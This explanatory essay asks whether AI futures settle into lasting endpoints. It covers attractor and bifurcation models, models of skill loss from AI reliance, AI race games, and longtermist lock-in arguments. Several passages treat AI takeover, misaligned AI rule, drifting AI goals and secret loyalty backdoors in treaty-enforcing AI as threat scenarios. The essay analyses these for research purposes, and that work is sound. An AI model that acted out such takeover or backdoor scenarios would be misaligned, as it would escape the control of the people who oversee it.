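Suppose that a number x describes who controls the decisions that matter. At x = −1 people control them, and at x = +1 AI systems do. Suppose also that x changes according to the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

The left side is how fast x changes. On the right, h is an outside push. A positive h might stand for competition that rewards companies and governments for handing decisions to AI, and a negative h for laws that keep people in charge. The equation is a standard teaching example, and nobody has derived it from facts about AI.

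When h is 0, the right side equals zero at x = −1, 0 and +1, so a world at exactly one of these points stays there. If x starts at 0.1, the right side is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, which is positive, so x rises toward 1. If x starts at 1.1, the right side is negative and x falls back toward 1. The points −1 and +1 are attractors, states toward which the system moves from all nearby starting points. The point 0 separates their basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each attractor. Every start below 0 leads to −1 and every start above 0 leads to +1, so two almost identical worlds that start at −0.01 and +0.01 end at opposite extremes.

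Increasing h moves all three points:

| h | Attractor on the human side | Dividing point | Attractor on the AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | None | None | 1.16 |

When h reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the attractor on the human side meets the dividing point and both disappear. A world under human control then slides all the way to the AI side, even though the push has grown only slightly. Likewise, the attractor on the AI side disappears when h falls below −0.385. *Position* (2026), a paper on modelling data that change over time, defines a bifurcation as a change in the structure or stability of attractors or their basins as some condition passes a critical value. Mathematicians call the type in which an attractor and a dividing point meet and disappear a saddle-node bifurcation,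 or a fold.

The change persists after the push is removed. If h returns from 0.4 to 0, x settles at +1, because that attractor still exists. Keeping h below 0.385 would have prevented the change, but bringing x back to the human side requires a push in the opposite direction that takes h below −0.385. The system shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

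A brief push past the threshold can be harmless. If h jumps from 0 to 0.5, x takes about five units of time to climb from −1 to 0. If h drops back to 0 before then, x returns to −1.

Slower recovery from small disturbances may be a warning sign that the bifurcation is near. At h = 0, a small disturbance near the attractor halves in about 0.35 units of time. At h = 0.3 this takes about 0.8 units, and the time keeps increasing as h approaches the bifurcation.

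### How long a stable state lasts

Real societies also suffer wars, accidents and surprising discoveries. Random shocks can represent these in the equation:

dx = (x − x³ + h) dt + √(2D) dW.

Here dW is a stream of small random shocks and D sets their strength. An unlucky run of shocks can now carry x over the dividing point, so neither attractor holds forever. It helps to imagine x as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. At h = 0 the height of the landscape is x⁴/4 − x²/2, so each valley is 0.25 lower than the ridge between them. When D is much smaller than 0.25, the average stay in a valley is roughly

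4.4 × exp(0.25/D).

If one unit of time is a year, this gives:

| D | Average stay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 years |
| 0.05 | 660 years |
| 0.025 | 98,000 years |

Halving D from 0.05 to 0.025 makes the average stay about 150 times as long without moving the attractors. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and an outcome called an attractor could last two generations or longer than recorded history. A forecaster who could measure the strength of shocks only to within a factor of two could not tell an average stay of 660 years from one of 98,000.

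A push toward the AI side also makes it easier for shocks to tip the system that way. With D at 0.025, increasing h from 0 to 0.2 cuts the average stay on the human side from 98,000 years to about 150, even though h is then only about halfway to the bifurcation. The average stay on the AI side rises to roughly 900 million years.

*Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025), a physics paper about a model of magnets, distinguishes three ways for a system to tip. Conditions can pass a bifurcation, shocks can carry the system across the dividing point, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving attractor. The paper suggests that estimates of how long a state lasts could also help researchers study groups of people and AI models. So far, published models of AI futures have focused more on where the attractors are than on how long the world would stay in them.

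### Which intelligence comes first

In *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, Williams (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that the future depends on whether AGI or "decentralised collective intelligence" (a network of cooperating minds without a central controller) arrives first. He expects power to concentrate in competing hierarchies if AGI comes first, and cooperation to become permanent if the network does. He calls these outcomes irreversible attractors and recommends delaying AGI while funding decentralised systems.

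His main equation is

dS/dt = f(S, λ),

where S is how centralised intelligence is and λ stands for outside conditions such as regulation. But Williams never says what f is. Without it, the equation says only that the rate of change depends on the present state and on conditions, which is also true of systems with one attractor or none. He assumes the thresholds beyond which each outcome locks in, and does not derive them. He also allows that a large enough outside force could reverse the outcome, which would make it a case of hysteresis and not strictly irreversible.

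Two of his other formulas are specific enough to check. One describes the share x of intelligent agents that cooperate:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D),

where P_C is the payoff from cooperating and P_D the payoff from competing. If these payoffs are constant and cooperation pays better, x rises to 1 from any starting share above zero. If competition pays better, x falls to 0 from any share below one. Either way there is only one attractor, so it makes no difference which kind of intelligence came first. Two basins appear only if the payoffs depend on x, for example if cooperation pays better once more than half of all agents cooperate. That may be true of AI, but it is what Williams would need to show.

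In his network model, a newcomer joins the AGI network with a probability equal to that network's share of existing connections. If the share is 60% and each newcomer adds one connection, the expected share after the next newcomer is still 60%. There is no threshold beyond which the larger network takes over. Early luck has lasting effects because the share drifts and then gradually settles, but it could settle at almost any value. A monopoly would require newcomers to favor the larger network by more than its share of connections.

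Williams does not measure any of these quantities. He proposes testing his ideas with simulations, historical cases of technological lock-in, and data on how researchers and computing power are distributed.

### Human skill and reliance on AI

Most of the more detailed models are about whether people keep their abilities as they use AI, and have no variable for who holds power. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three variables: human cognitive ability (H), the quality of the data that people and AI produce (Q), and the capability of AI models (M). People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI, and the variables change according to

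dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M.

A is the amount of AI-generated content, set at αuM, and S is the noise this content adds to training data, set at βA. The three r terms are outside help from education, data curation and technical innovation. The idea is that people who rely on AI think less and write worse material, and that AI models trained on this material get worse too. Wu and his co-authors report a critical level of reliance above which the healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to one with little diversity of ideas.

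However, the equations as written have no such tipping point. For any fixed u above zero, they are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. If a and b are both 1 and there is no outside help, H settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when u is 0.2, 1 when u is 0.5, and 0.25 when u is 0.8. The loss is large but smooth, and reducing u again would reverse it. The "critical" level in the simulation is where the curve for data quality changes most sharply. A real tipping point might appear if people relied more on AI as it improved, so that u rose with M, but the model holds u fixed. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated, and none of its parameters is measured.

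Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, do find a genuine saddle-node bifurcation. They begin with equations that psychologists use to study ageing. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and Y is crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. Reasoning helps people to gain knowledge, and knowledge helps them to reason. AI then changes the strength of these links:

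dX/dt = μ_x + (β_x + ω_x F)X + (γ_xy + ω_xy F)Y

dY/dt = μ_y + (β_y + ω_y F)Y + (γ_yx + ω_yx F)X.

The μ terms are constant inputs, the β terms describe how each ability fades or sustains itself, and the γ terms link the abilities to each other. F equals R⁴/(1 + R⁴), where R is the ratio of AI ability to human ability, so F rises from 0 towards 1 as R increases. The ω terms set how much AI strengthens or weakens each part. AI ability, Z, quickly settles at a ceiling that depends partly on X and Y and partly on a separate quantity K₀.

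Without AI, X settles at about 88 and Y at about 105, on an IQ-like scale. In the main example, AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, with a maximum effect 1.5 times the link's strength. As K₀ rises, both abilities fall. At K₀ = 11.98, with X at 51 and Y at 33, the stable state meets a dividing point and disappears, leaving no equilibrium with positive knowledge. As K₀ approaches this bifurcation, recovery from small disturbances slows, as in the simple equation. The recovery time is 28 years when K₀ is 2 below the bifurcation and 431 years when it is 0.005 below.

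AI's ability is about 33 at this tipping point, lower than the 52 at the benchmark where the model starts, because the ceiling on AI falls as people become less capable. The collapse happens because human ability falls even faster.

The benchmark comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain AGI test, and the parameters for ageing are illustrative. The ω terms, which decide the outcome, do not come from data, so Jolakoski and colleagues try a range of values. With other values, both abilities improve, or one improves while the other declines, and in one case both rise and fall in a cycle of 31.5 years. The conditions for a tipping point are also uncertain, because they depend on how much of the upkeep of knowledge reasoning provides, which cannot be determined from data on ageing. If reasoning provides all of it, AI's maximum effect must reach 0.89 times the strength of the link to produce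 a tipping point. If 30% comes from elsewhere, the figure is 1.87 times.

### The model with the most data

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the most serious attempt to fit a model to evidence. H is human ability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is AI ability as a fraction of expert ability:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

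People learn through practice and forget through disuse. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others do too. If K is below 1, there are two attractors, one where people keep all their ability and delegate nothing, and one where they have no ability and delegate everything. The first loses stability when K reaches 1.

In a simulation with random variation between people, ability collapses at a lower K because shocks push people into the other basin while the healthy attractor still exists. Average ability stays above 0.8 while K is below 0.8, but drops to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. The threshold of 0.85 must therefore depend on the strength of the shocks as well as on what AI can do, and probably also on how long the simulation runs.

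Some of the parameters come from data. Park and colleagues fitted β, the rate of forgetting, to studies of students using GPT-4, doctors performing AI-assisted colonoscopies, people navigating by GPS, and airline pilots using autopilot. Each fit matches one parameter to one observed decline, so a close match was almost guaranteed. A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA school assessments in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the learning equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores.

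But this test takes D from figures on internet use, so it doesn't check the equation for delegation. The two basins exist because the equations are coupled, and that coupling is still untested. Internet use also rose alongside many other changes in schools and childhood.

Park and his co-authors also conclude that people who lose their abilities could hardly regain them, because recovery would take on the order of 100/α. That is too pessimistic for a society that stops delegating. If D is held at 0, ability recovers from zero to half in about 4.6/α under their first equation, more than twenty times as fast. The trap comes mainly from the second equation, in which people imitate one another. Full delegation remains stable even when K is 0, so people in the model would keep handing every task to an AI that could do nothing.

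By their measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, with a score of 0.86. If the model is right, later school and professional tests should begin to show a collapse in unassisted ability. This prediction makes the model more testable than the others, though widespread loss of skill would not by itself determine who governs. It could lead to gradual disempowerment, but less capable people might also keep control of AI that did as they asked.

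Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, address control more directly. They treat a system's capability and people's ability to steer it as separate variables, each with its own bifurcation. In their model, control can be lost suddenly and with hysteresis, and greater capability does not imply greater control.

### Race games and their equilibria

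Game-theoretic models can also produce a small number of outcomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike one another.

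At a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability. By cutting safety slightly, by an amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more than a rival's. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it wins with probability 1/n and is then more likely to cause a disaster. These balance when

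s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Enmity and number of teams | Teams know nothing about ability | Each team knows its own ability | All teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
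| e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams know less about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to take risks.

A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily an attractor, because its definition describes choices that nobody wants to change alone, but not how teams would arrive at them. In the cooperation equation, if P_C − P_D equals x − 0.5, nobody gains by switching when exactly half of all agents cooperate (x = 0.5), so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is a dividing point that the system moves away from after any small change. If slightly more than half cooperate, cooperation soon spreads to everyone, and if slightly fewer do, it dies out.

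The AI race model needs a rule for how teams adjust before we can tell which kind of equilibrium it has. Armstrong and colleagues informally suggest that each team cuts safety a little, then a little more, as its rivals do the same. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 start at full safety, and each repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's last choice. Safety falls from 100% to 82%, 70%, 62% and 57%, and approaches 50%, so the equilibrium is an attractor under this rule. If teams overreacted to one another, they might swing back and forth around it without settling.

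Even then, the race may end before safety reaches its equilibrium. After two rounds of replies, the chance of disaster is 30%, compared with 50% at equilibrium, so a short race could be safer than a long one. The attractor here is also a level of caution during the race rather than a lasting condition of the world. The model ends with a working AI or a disaster and does not cover what the winner does next.

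### Does the analogy fit?

The simple equation represents who is in control as a single number, but it is not obvious what to measure. AI systems might make 99% of a country's decisions while people could still switch them off. Or people might sign every order while relying on AI advice they could not judge. Averaging such measures would hide the difference between giving advice and holding power.

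One variable also can't distinguish all the endpoints that forecasters discuss. People are in charge under both shared human control and rule by a small group, so both would be at x = −1. A second variable, for how widely people share power, would separate them. To include a lasting limit on AI and no takeoff, the model would also need a variable for how capable AI is and some way to show whether people are holding it back.

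The number of endings can be the author's choice too. An equation of the form x − x³ + h can have at most two attractors, whatever value h takes. Now consider

dx/dt = −x(x² − 1)(x² − 4).

This equation has three attractors, at −2, 0 and +2, with dividing points at −1 and +1. The middle attractor could represent people and AI sharing control indefinitely. No evidence about AI favours the equation with two endings over the one with three, so we can't use either to work out how many endings there are.

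*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) starts from enough variables to give some 15 million combinations, but it doesn't propose any law by which the world would tend toward a few of them. If the future has only a handful of attractors, researchers would have to discover this by studying how the variables affect one another.

The most serious problem is that attractors belong to fixed rules, while AI may change the rules. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, runs into this difficulty. He models the rate v at which a civilisation produces knowledge:

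dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv.

In the model, existing knowledge helps to create more, resource limits slow growth, and some knowledge is lost. If a, b and c are constant and bc/a is below 1/4, there are two attractors, one where knowledge production stops and another where it continues at a high rate. With bc/a at 0.05, a civilisation's knowledge production falls to zero if it starts at 5% of the maximum rate, but rises to 95% if it starts at 10%. If bc/a is above 1/4, production always stops.

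Dolgonosov fits the model to patent data, but he says this picture holds only if a, b and c change much more slowly than v, and rapid AI progress might change them just as quickly. The model would then need a separate account of how they change, and he says the data to calibrate one do not yet exist.

The model of human cognition has a similar problem. Its human abilities take 20 to 60 years to settle, and each attractor is defined for a fixed K₀, the part of AI ability that does not depend on people. K₀ is very unlikely to stay constant for decades during a takeoff. The attractor would keep shifting as human abilities moved toward it, and they might never reach it. Jolakoski and his co-authors say they have not tested what happens when human and machine ability change at comparable speeds.

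Unlike lakes, people also react to forecasts, and a government might change course because of one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that awareness of a possible loss of control already affects public opinion and expert debate, and may change the decisions that would lead to that loss. The paper recommends modelling AI futures as branching social and technical paths, and predicts that these paths will be less smooth than accounts of gradual disempowerment usually suggest.

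A lasting outcome doesn't have to be an attractor, either. Human extinction is permanent, but a world with a small surviving population might recover instead of moving toward extinction, in which case extinction would not be an attractor. Longtermist philosophers, who study how present choices affect the distant future, use "attractor state" more loosely, so their arguments about permanence don't depend on these equations.

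### Why the vocabulary may still be useful

These objections count against using attractors to predict endings, but the ideas can still help people ask better questions. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) asks which patterns of human and AI behaviour people want to make stable, and which feedback loops between AI, institutions and infrastructure might run away. Neither question requires knowing the true equation. For example, a company that removes its manual procedures because AI works well makes it harder to stop using AI later, whether or not anyone can calculate a threshold.

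Hysteresis also strengthens the case for acting early. Governments could wait for clear evidence of harm before responding if lost control returned as soon as the pressure eased, but if it did not, that response might come too late. To decide whether to wait, officials need to know whether the loss of control would reverse itself, which they can investigate without forecasting the final state of the world.

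An experiment cited by both Park and Jolakoski shows what such evidence might look like. Among nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better in mathematics practice but scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without AI. A version designed as a tutor brought a larger gain in practice and no significant loss in the exam. Reliance can reduce unassisted performance, and the design of the AI affects how much. The experiment does not show whether the loss lasts, but retesting the students after a term without AI would help to find out. A government office could learn something similar about control by running for a month without its AI systems.

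## Whether an end state could last: the arguments about lock-in

Much of the thinking about how long a future state of the world could last comes from philosophers who ask whether anything people do now will matter in a million years. One doubt is that later events will swamp the effects of any present action. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In their 2019 draft, they considered it the most serious objection to their view that effects on the far future matter most. They replied that the world might settle into a condition it would hardly ever leave, and that anything influencing which condition this was would then have lasting effects.

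### From attractor states to persistent states

The 2019 draft calls such a condition an "attractor state". If every possible state of the world at a single moment, specified in full detail, is a point in a space, then history is a path through that space. An attractor state is a region that the world tends not to leave for an extremely long time once it has entered. The later version, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), renames it a "persistent state".

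The new name no longer suggests that something draws the world towards the condition. Greaves and MacAskill never required this, even in 2019. The later version is also more cautious than the draft, which says the world is "fairly likely" to settle into one of several such states in the foreseeable future. The later version says only that it might. In both versions, the world stays in the state for a very long time. That is enough for philosophers who ask where money would do the most good, since a small change in the odds between two very long futures could be worth a great deal, but a forecaster also needs to know the odds themselves.

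The revised definition is looser than it looks, because it requires only that the expected time in the state be extremely long, and a small chance of lasting extremely long can be enough to meet that requirement. If a regime has a 99% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, its expected life is about ten million years. The revised definition counts this regime as persistent, but the 2019 wording would exclude it.

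Extinction is the clearest persistent state because it would last without anyone maintaining it. No survivors would remain to reverse it, and the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. Human survival is also persistent, but less so, because humans would have to survive every later danger.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that human extinction, though permanent, might not leave this part of the cosmos permanently without a civilisation. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle the region. If each chance is 50%, the chance that the region stays empty is 25%.

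Greaves and MacAskill describe two other persistent states. One is AI takeover. In the other, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and conquers its rivals. AI police and soldiers keep its leader in power, and before he dies he hands control to an AI that shares his goals. In both cases the eventual ruler is software, which doesn't age and can copy itself, but it still has to work to keep control after gaining it.

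### How quickly a difference fades

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts the doubt about washing out into numbers. Suppose that events which would erase a difference occur at a constant average rate of r per year. (This r has nothing to do with the r of the growth models.) The chance that the difference survives for t years is

exp(−rt),

and it lasts 1/r years on average.

| r per year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
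|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Suppose a reform prevents a dictatorship. The difference it makes could disappear because a dictatorship arises later anyway, or because the one it prevented would have collapsed by itself. Either way, the world ends up as it would have been without the reform. If a dictatorship would arise forty years later regardless, preventing the first one makes only forty years' difference, even if the later one lasts a million years. Since r includes both kinds of event, it is not quite the rate at which an endpoint ends. To estimate how long an endpoint lasts, a forecaster can use the same formula but count only the events that would end it.

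Tarsney calculates how low r must be for a million dollars spent on preventing an existential catastrophe to do more expected good than the same sum spent on public health in poor countries. On his deliberately pessimistic assumptions, r must be below about 0.000135 (an average duration of 7,400 years) if people eventually settle other stars, and below about 0.000000012 (83 million years) if they never do. But if the money reduces the risk 5,000 times as effectively as he first assumes, and civilisation in the Solar System becomes 100 times as valuable as today's, the second threshold rises to about 0.006 (170 years). These figures show what a donor would have to believe about r to choose prevention, and are not estimates of r itself.

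The main dispute is over r, which the evidence hardly constrains. For the survival of civilisation, Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 0.01, but he sees no clear reason to rule out a value so low that nothing would erase the difference before the last stars burn out. This is partly because another civilisation might replace a lost one, and plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

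Ignorance about r makes very long durations more likely than a single middling estimate suggests. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000001. The chance that the difference lasts 10,000 years is then

0.5 × exp(−10) + 0.5 × exp(−0.01) ≈ 49.5%.

Using the average rate of about 0.0005 would give less than 1%. If the difference lasts 10,000 years, that is strong evidence that r is low.

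Tarsney expects r to be higher for values and institutions than for extinction, because people can undo a reform or achieve it later if it fails now. This fits the historical record, in which governments and moral codes have changed often. People who expect lock-in claim that AI could lower r for an institution almost to the very low rate for extinction.

### How AGI could hold an institution in place

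The fullest case for this claim is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They count a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature may keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, the winner's government might change many times, but the victory could still determine much of what followed.

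The argument for lock-in begins with how a goal could be stored. Later generations can argue over what a written constitution means, but AGI would make it possible to preserve a whole mind that understands the constitution and can judge cases its founders never imagined. Digital error correction could keep that mind's data intact for millions or billions of years, and copies in many places could protect it against local accidents.

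Adding copies protects a goal against separate failures but does little against a failure that hits every copy at once. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and replaces failed copies at the end of the year. The chance that all ten fail in a given year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if a war or a shared design flaw destroys every copy once in 100,000 years on average, the goal will survive for only about 100,000 years on average.

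Someone then has to carry out the stored goal. Human officials never serve an institution's purpose perfectly, because they also want status, safety and money. AGI could do all the work instead. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that, with enough time and effort, developers could make AI more reliable than people by building it to pursue one goal, testing it in simulated crises, and perhaps reading its thoughts. They do not claim that anyone will manage this. If nobody does and companies keep building more capable AI anyway, they think the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

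That reply is weaker than it appears, because a misaligned AI also has to build successors that share its goals. If the problem is too hard for people, it may be hard for the AI too. Such an AI could take over and leave people permanently powerless while its own goals keep changing.

Even if an AI starts with the right goal, that goal may change as the AI learns. People seem to store their values in habits and intuitions, and if AI does the same, new experience might change those values. The proposed remedy is to load the original version of the AI for hard decisions. Since the original would lack information about recent events, the institution would run several copies, brief each one differently, and let them debate. It could also reset AI systems that do routine work, have other systems monitor those that need long memories, and settle disagreements by majority vote.

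Voting among the copies removes random errors, but it won't catch a mistake that every copy makes from the same evidence. Whoever writes the briefings also gains influence over the verdict, though using several different briefings would reduce that influence. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any idea that might change its values, even if that meant ending philosophy or technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that an institution that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

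The last requirement is to survive attack and disaster. Natural disasters big enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and they do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust for a few years, so an AI institution with energy sources other than sunlight could outlast them. An institution with unchallenged economic and military dominance could also guard against human enemies by building enough loyal AI to watch everyone who might make weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or escape into space. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, the three researchers think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met more powerful aliens or usable energy eventually ran out.

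This is a good argument that long-lasting rule is possible, but it starts from a world where the hardest political struggle is already over. It also depends on several techniques that nobody has tested on AGI, and a flaw common to all of them would matter more than how many there are.

### From ten years in power to a million

MacAskill's essay for Forethought goes further and argues that events within people's lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects of this kind. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is. Nothing in the past has clearly met this standard. But he compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably before it settles, and he thinks new technology could remove most of the causes of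 historical change.

| Past cause of change | What might remove it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Longer lives, or digital copies of a ruler's mind | The ruler not changing her mind |
| Children reject their parents' values | Choosing the values of AI systems and, later, of children | Agreement among those who choose |
| People change their minds | Technology that lets people fix their own beliefs | People wanting to fix them |
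| Inventions upset the balance of power | Technological maturity, when nothing important remains to be invented | Keeping power until then |
| Leaders make mistakes | Much better AI forecasts and plans | The AI having no blind spots of its own |
| Rivals compete | A dominant power, or defences that attackers cannot overcome | No rival finding a way through |

The ability to copy and design minds would make a dictatorship very different from those of the past. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need much surveillance, because the population could consist largely of AI systems that sincerely approve of the regime. Designing minds could also preserve a democracy's moral mistakes. If moral progress depends partly on new generations seeing things afresh, parents and companies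 that choose what the next generation believes could unintentionally end that progress.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to develop the means to stay in power for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. Lock-in might therefore be decided before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved something like this. Their constitution has preserved recognisable liberal values for nearly 250 years, and if the United States builds superintelligence first, AI might enforce a version of them indefinitely.

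A simple calculation shows how demanding escape velocity is. Let each period in power be twice as long as the last, starting with ten years, and suppose that the government has a 20% chance of falling in each period. The yearly risk roughly halves each time, but the chance of lasting through ten periods, about 10,000 years, is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Now suppose the risk per period also halves, from 20% to 10%, 5% and so on. The chance of never falling is

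0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%.

In that case, the yearly risk has to fall by about three-quarters from each period to the next. It has to fall faster than the time in power grows.

MacAskill's historical examples show mainly that rulers try to entrench themselves. Mary I ordered the English to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. Hitler and Pol Pot purged their rivals, but Hitler's regime collapsed within about twelve years and Pol Pot's within about four. These cases suggest that r was high with the tools available then, so his argument requires AI to lower r for rulers with the same motives.

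### What rivals could undo

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution, but one may never emerge. Forethought gives several reasons why competition might still end in lock-in. A small lead during an intelligence explosion could grow into a decisive advantage. A country that locked in its own institutions without ruling the world might later become dominant, or simply keep its share of power. Two countries could also build AI armies and police forces that obey a common treaty, much as rivals do in *AI 2027*, if each could examine the other's systems well enough to verify their loyalty.

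None of these is certain to happen, and a lead in software would still have to be turned into military power. The treaty requires a reliable way to tell what an AI's weights will make it do, and each side has a strong motive to hide a backdoor that makes the AI secretly loyal to it. Until that method exists, a treaty enforced by AI would be at least as vulnerable to cheating as one enforced by people.

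Lock-in might also survive without dominance or trust if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks star systems may be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely, whereas castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways round them. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. Whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might hold most of the universe's resources permanently.

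But defence would have to keep its advantage until every important weapon had been invented. A single period in which attack was easier could change the borders. Even a permanent balance of power would fix only who owned what, so a democracy could still become a dictatorship within stable borders.

Competition could also change the world without war. Groups that expand quickly end up with more territory, so values that favour expansion might eventually win. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that AI systems with almost any goal would be equally good at gaining resources, which would largely remove this advantage. But that holds only if all the systems choose to compete, since a society that preferred to leave most stars untouched would still lose ground to one that wanted them all.

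### What rulers could choose to change

A ruler who can keep power forever may not want to. Forethought defines path-dependence broadly enough to include rulers who could change their society but never do, so whether an end state lasts depends largely on how its rulers would behave. A dictator might share power or reconsider her values, and even a small tendency to do so would matter over very long periods. If she had a one in a thousand chance of giving up power each year, her rule would last a thousand years on average, even if nobody could overthrow her.

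MacAskill replies that a dictator has less reason to reconsider than anyone else, because nobody can make her answer an opposing argument. He adds that people who seize global power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic. He also argues that a zealot could use self-modification to make his faith immune to evidence, or to make himself want both to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire. If the technology worked as the zealot intended, it would remove the yearly chance that he changes his mind.

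*AGI and Lock-in* says that perhaps almost no one would want to bind themselves so completely by creating an institution they could not later change. It also says that people who start with very different values might reach similar conclusions after enough reflection. In that case, several different rulers could bring about much the same future, so who rules would matter less than it seems to. Only institutions that refused to think hard about ethics would remain permanently different.

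But a change of policy does not always change the endpoint, since a dictator who becomes kinder after 500 years is still a dictator. The test for the six endpoints is whether rulers give power away, and history has many more examples of people holding on to power than giving it up. MacAskill adds that rulers with much longer lives would have more to gain from staying in power, and that keeping power can look like a moral duty. For example, a liberal government that could prevent a fascist takeover in the distant future might think it reckless not to.

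This makes some attempt at lock-in fairly likely once the technology exists. An intelligence explosion would increase the temptation, since governments might need mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and could use the same system to stay in power. But an attempt would fail if the ruler's AI were disloyal, a rival intervened, or a successor gave up control.

MacAskill himself does not treat lock-in as certain. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. That would leave two-thirds of today's uncertainty in place. Suppose, to simplify, that the future will be either good or bad, with even odds. A third less variance could mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would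 give about 79% to one outcome and 21% to the other. It could equally mean a one-third chance that the outcome is completely settled by 2100 and a two-thirds chance that nothing has changed. The estimate is a personal judgement about value, not a measurement.

### Which endpoints could last

Most of these mechanisms preserve whatever arrangement controls them. An army of loyal AI could protect a dictator or enforce a constitution that guarantees free elections. The arguments therefore give little reason to expect one endpoint over another, but they are relevant to how stable each would be once the world reached it.

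| Endpoint | Reason it might last | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Extinction needs no upkeep; surviving people would face rulers that can copy themselves | AI rulers split, change their goals or restore human power |
| Rule by a small group | Loyal AI replaces soldiers, officials and heirs | Rulers share power, fight one another or lose control of the AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose the wealth and skills they would need to recover | People organise while they still can, or one group seizes power |
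| Shared human control | AI enforces rules that keep power divided | A faction captures the AI, or the rules fail in new conditions |
| A lasting limit on AI | Governments keep detecting and punishing violations | A government cheats, or advanced AI becomes cheap to build |
| No takeoff | The technology stays too difficult | Somebody makes it work |

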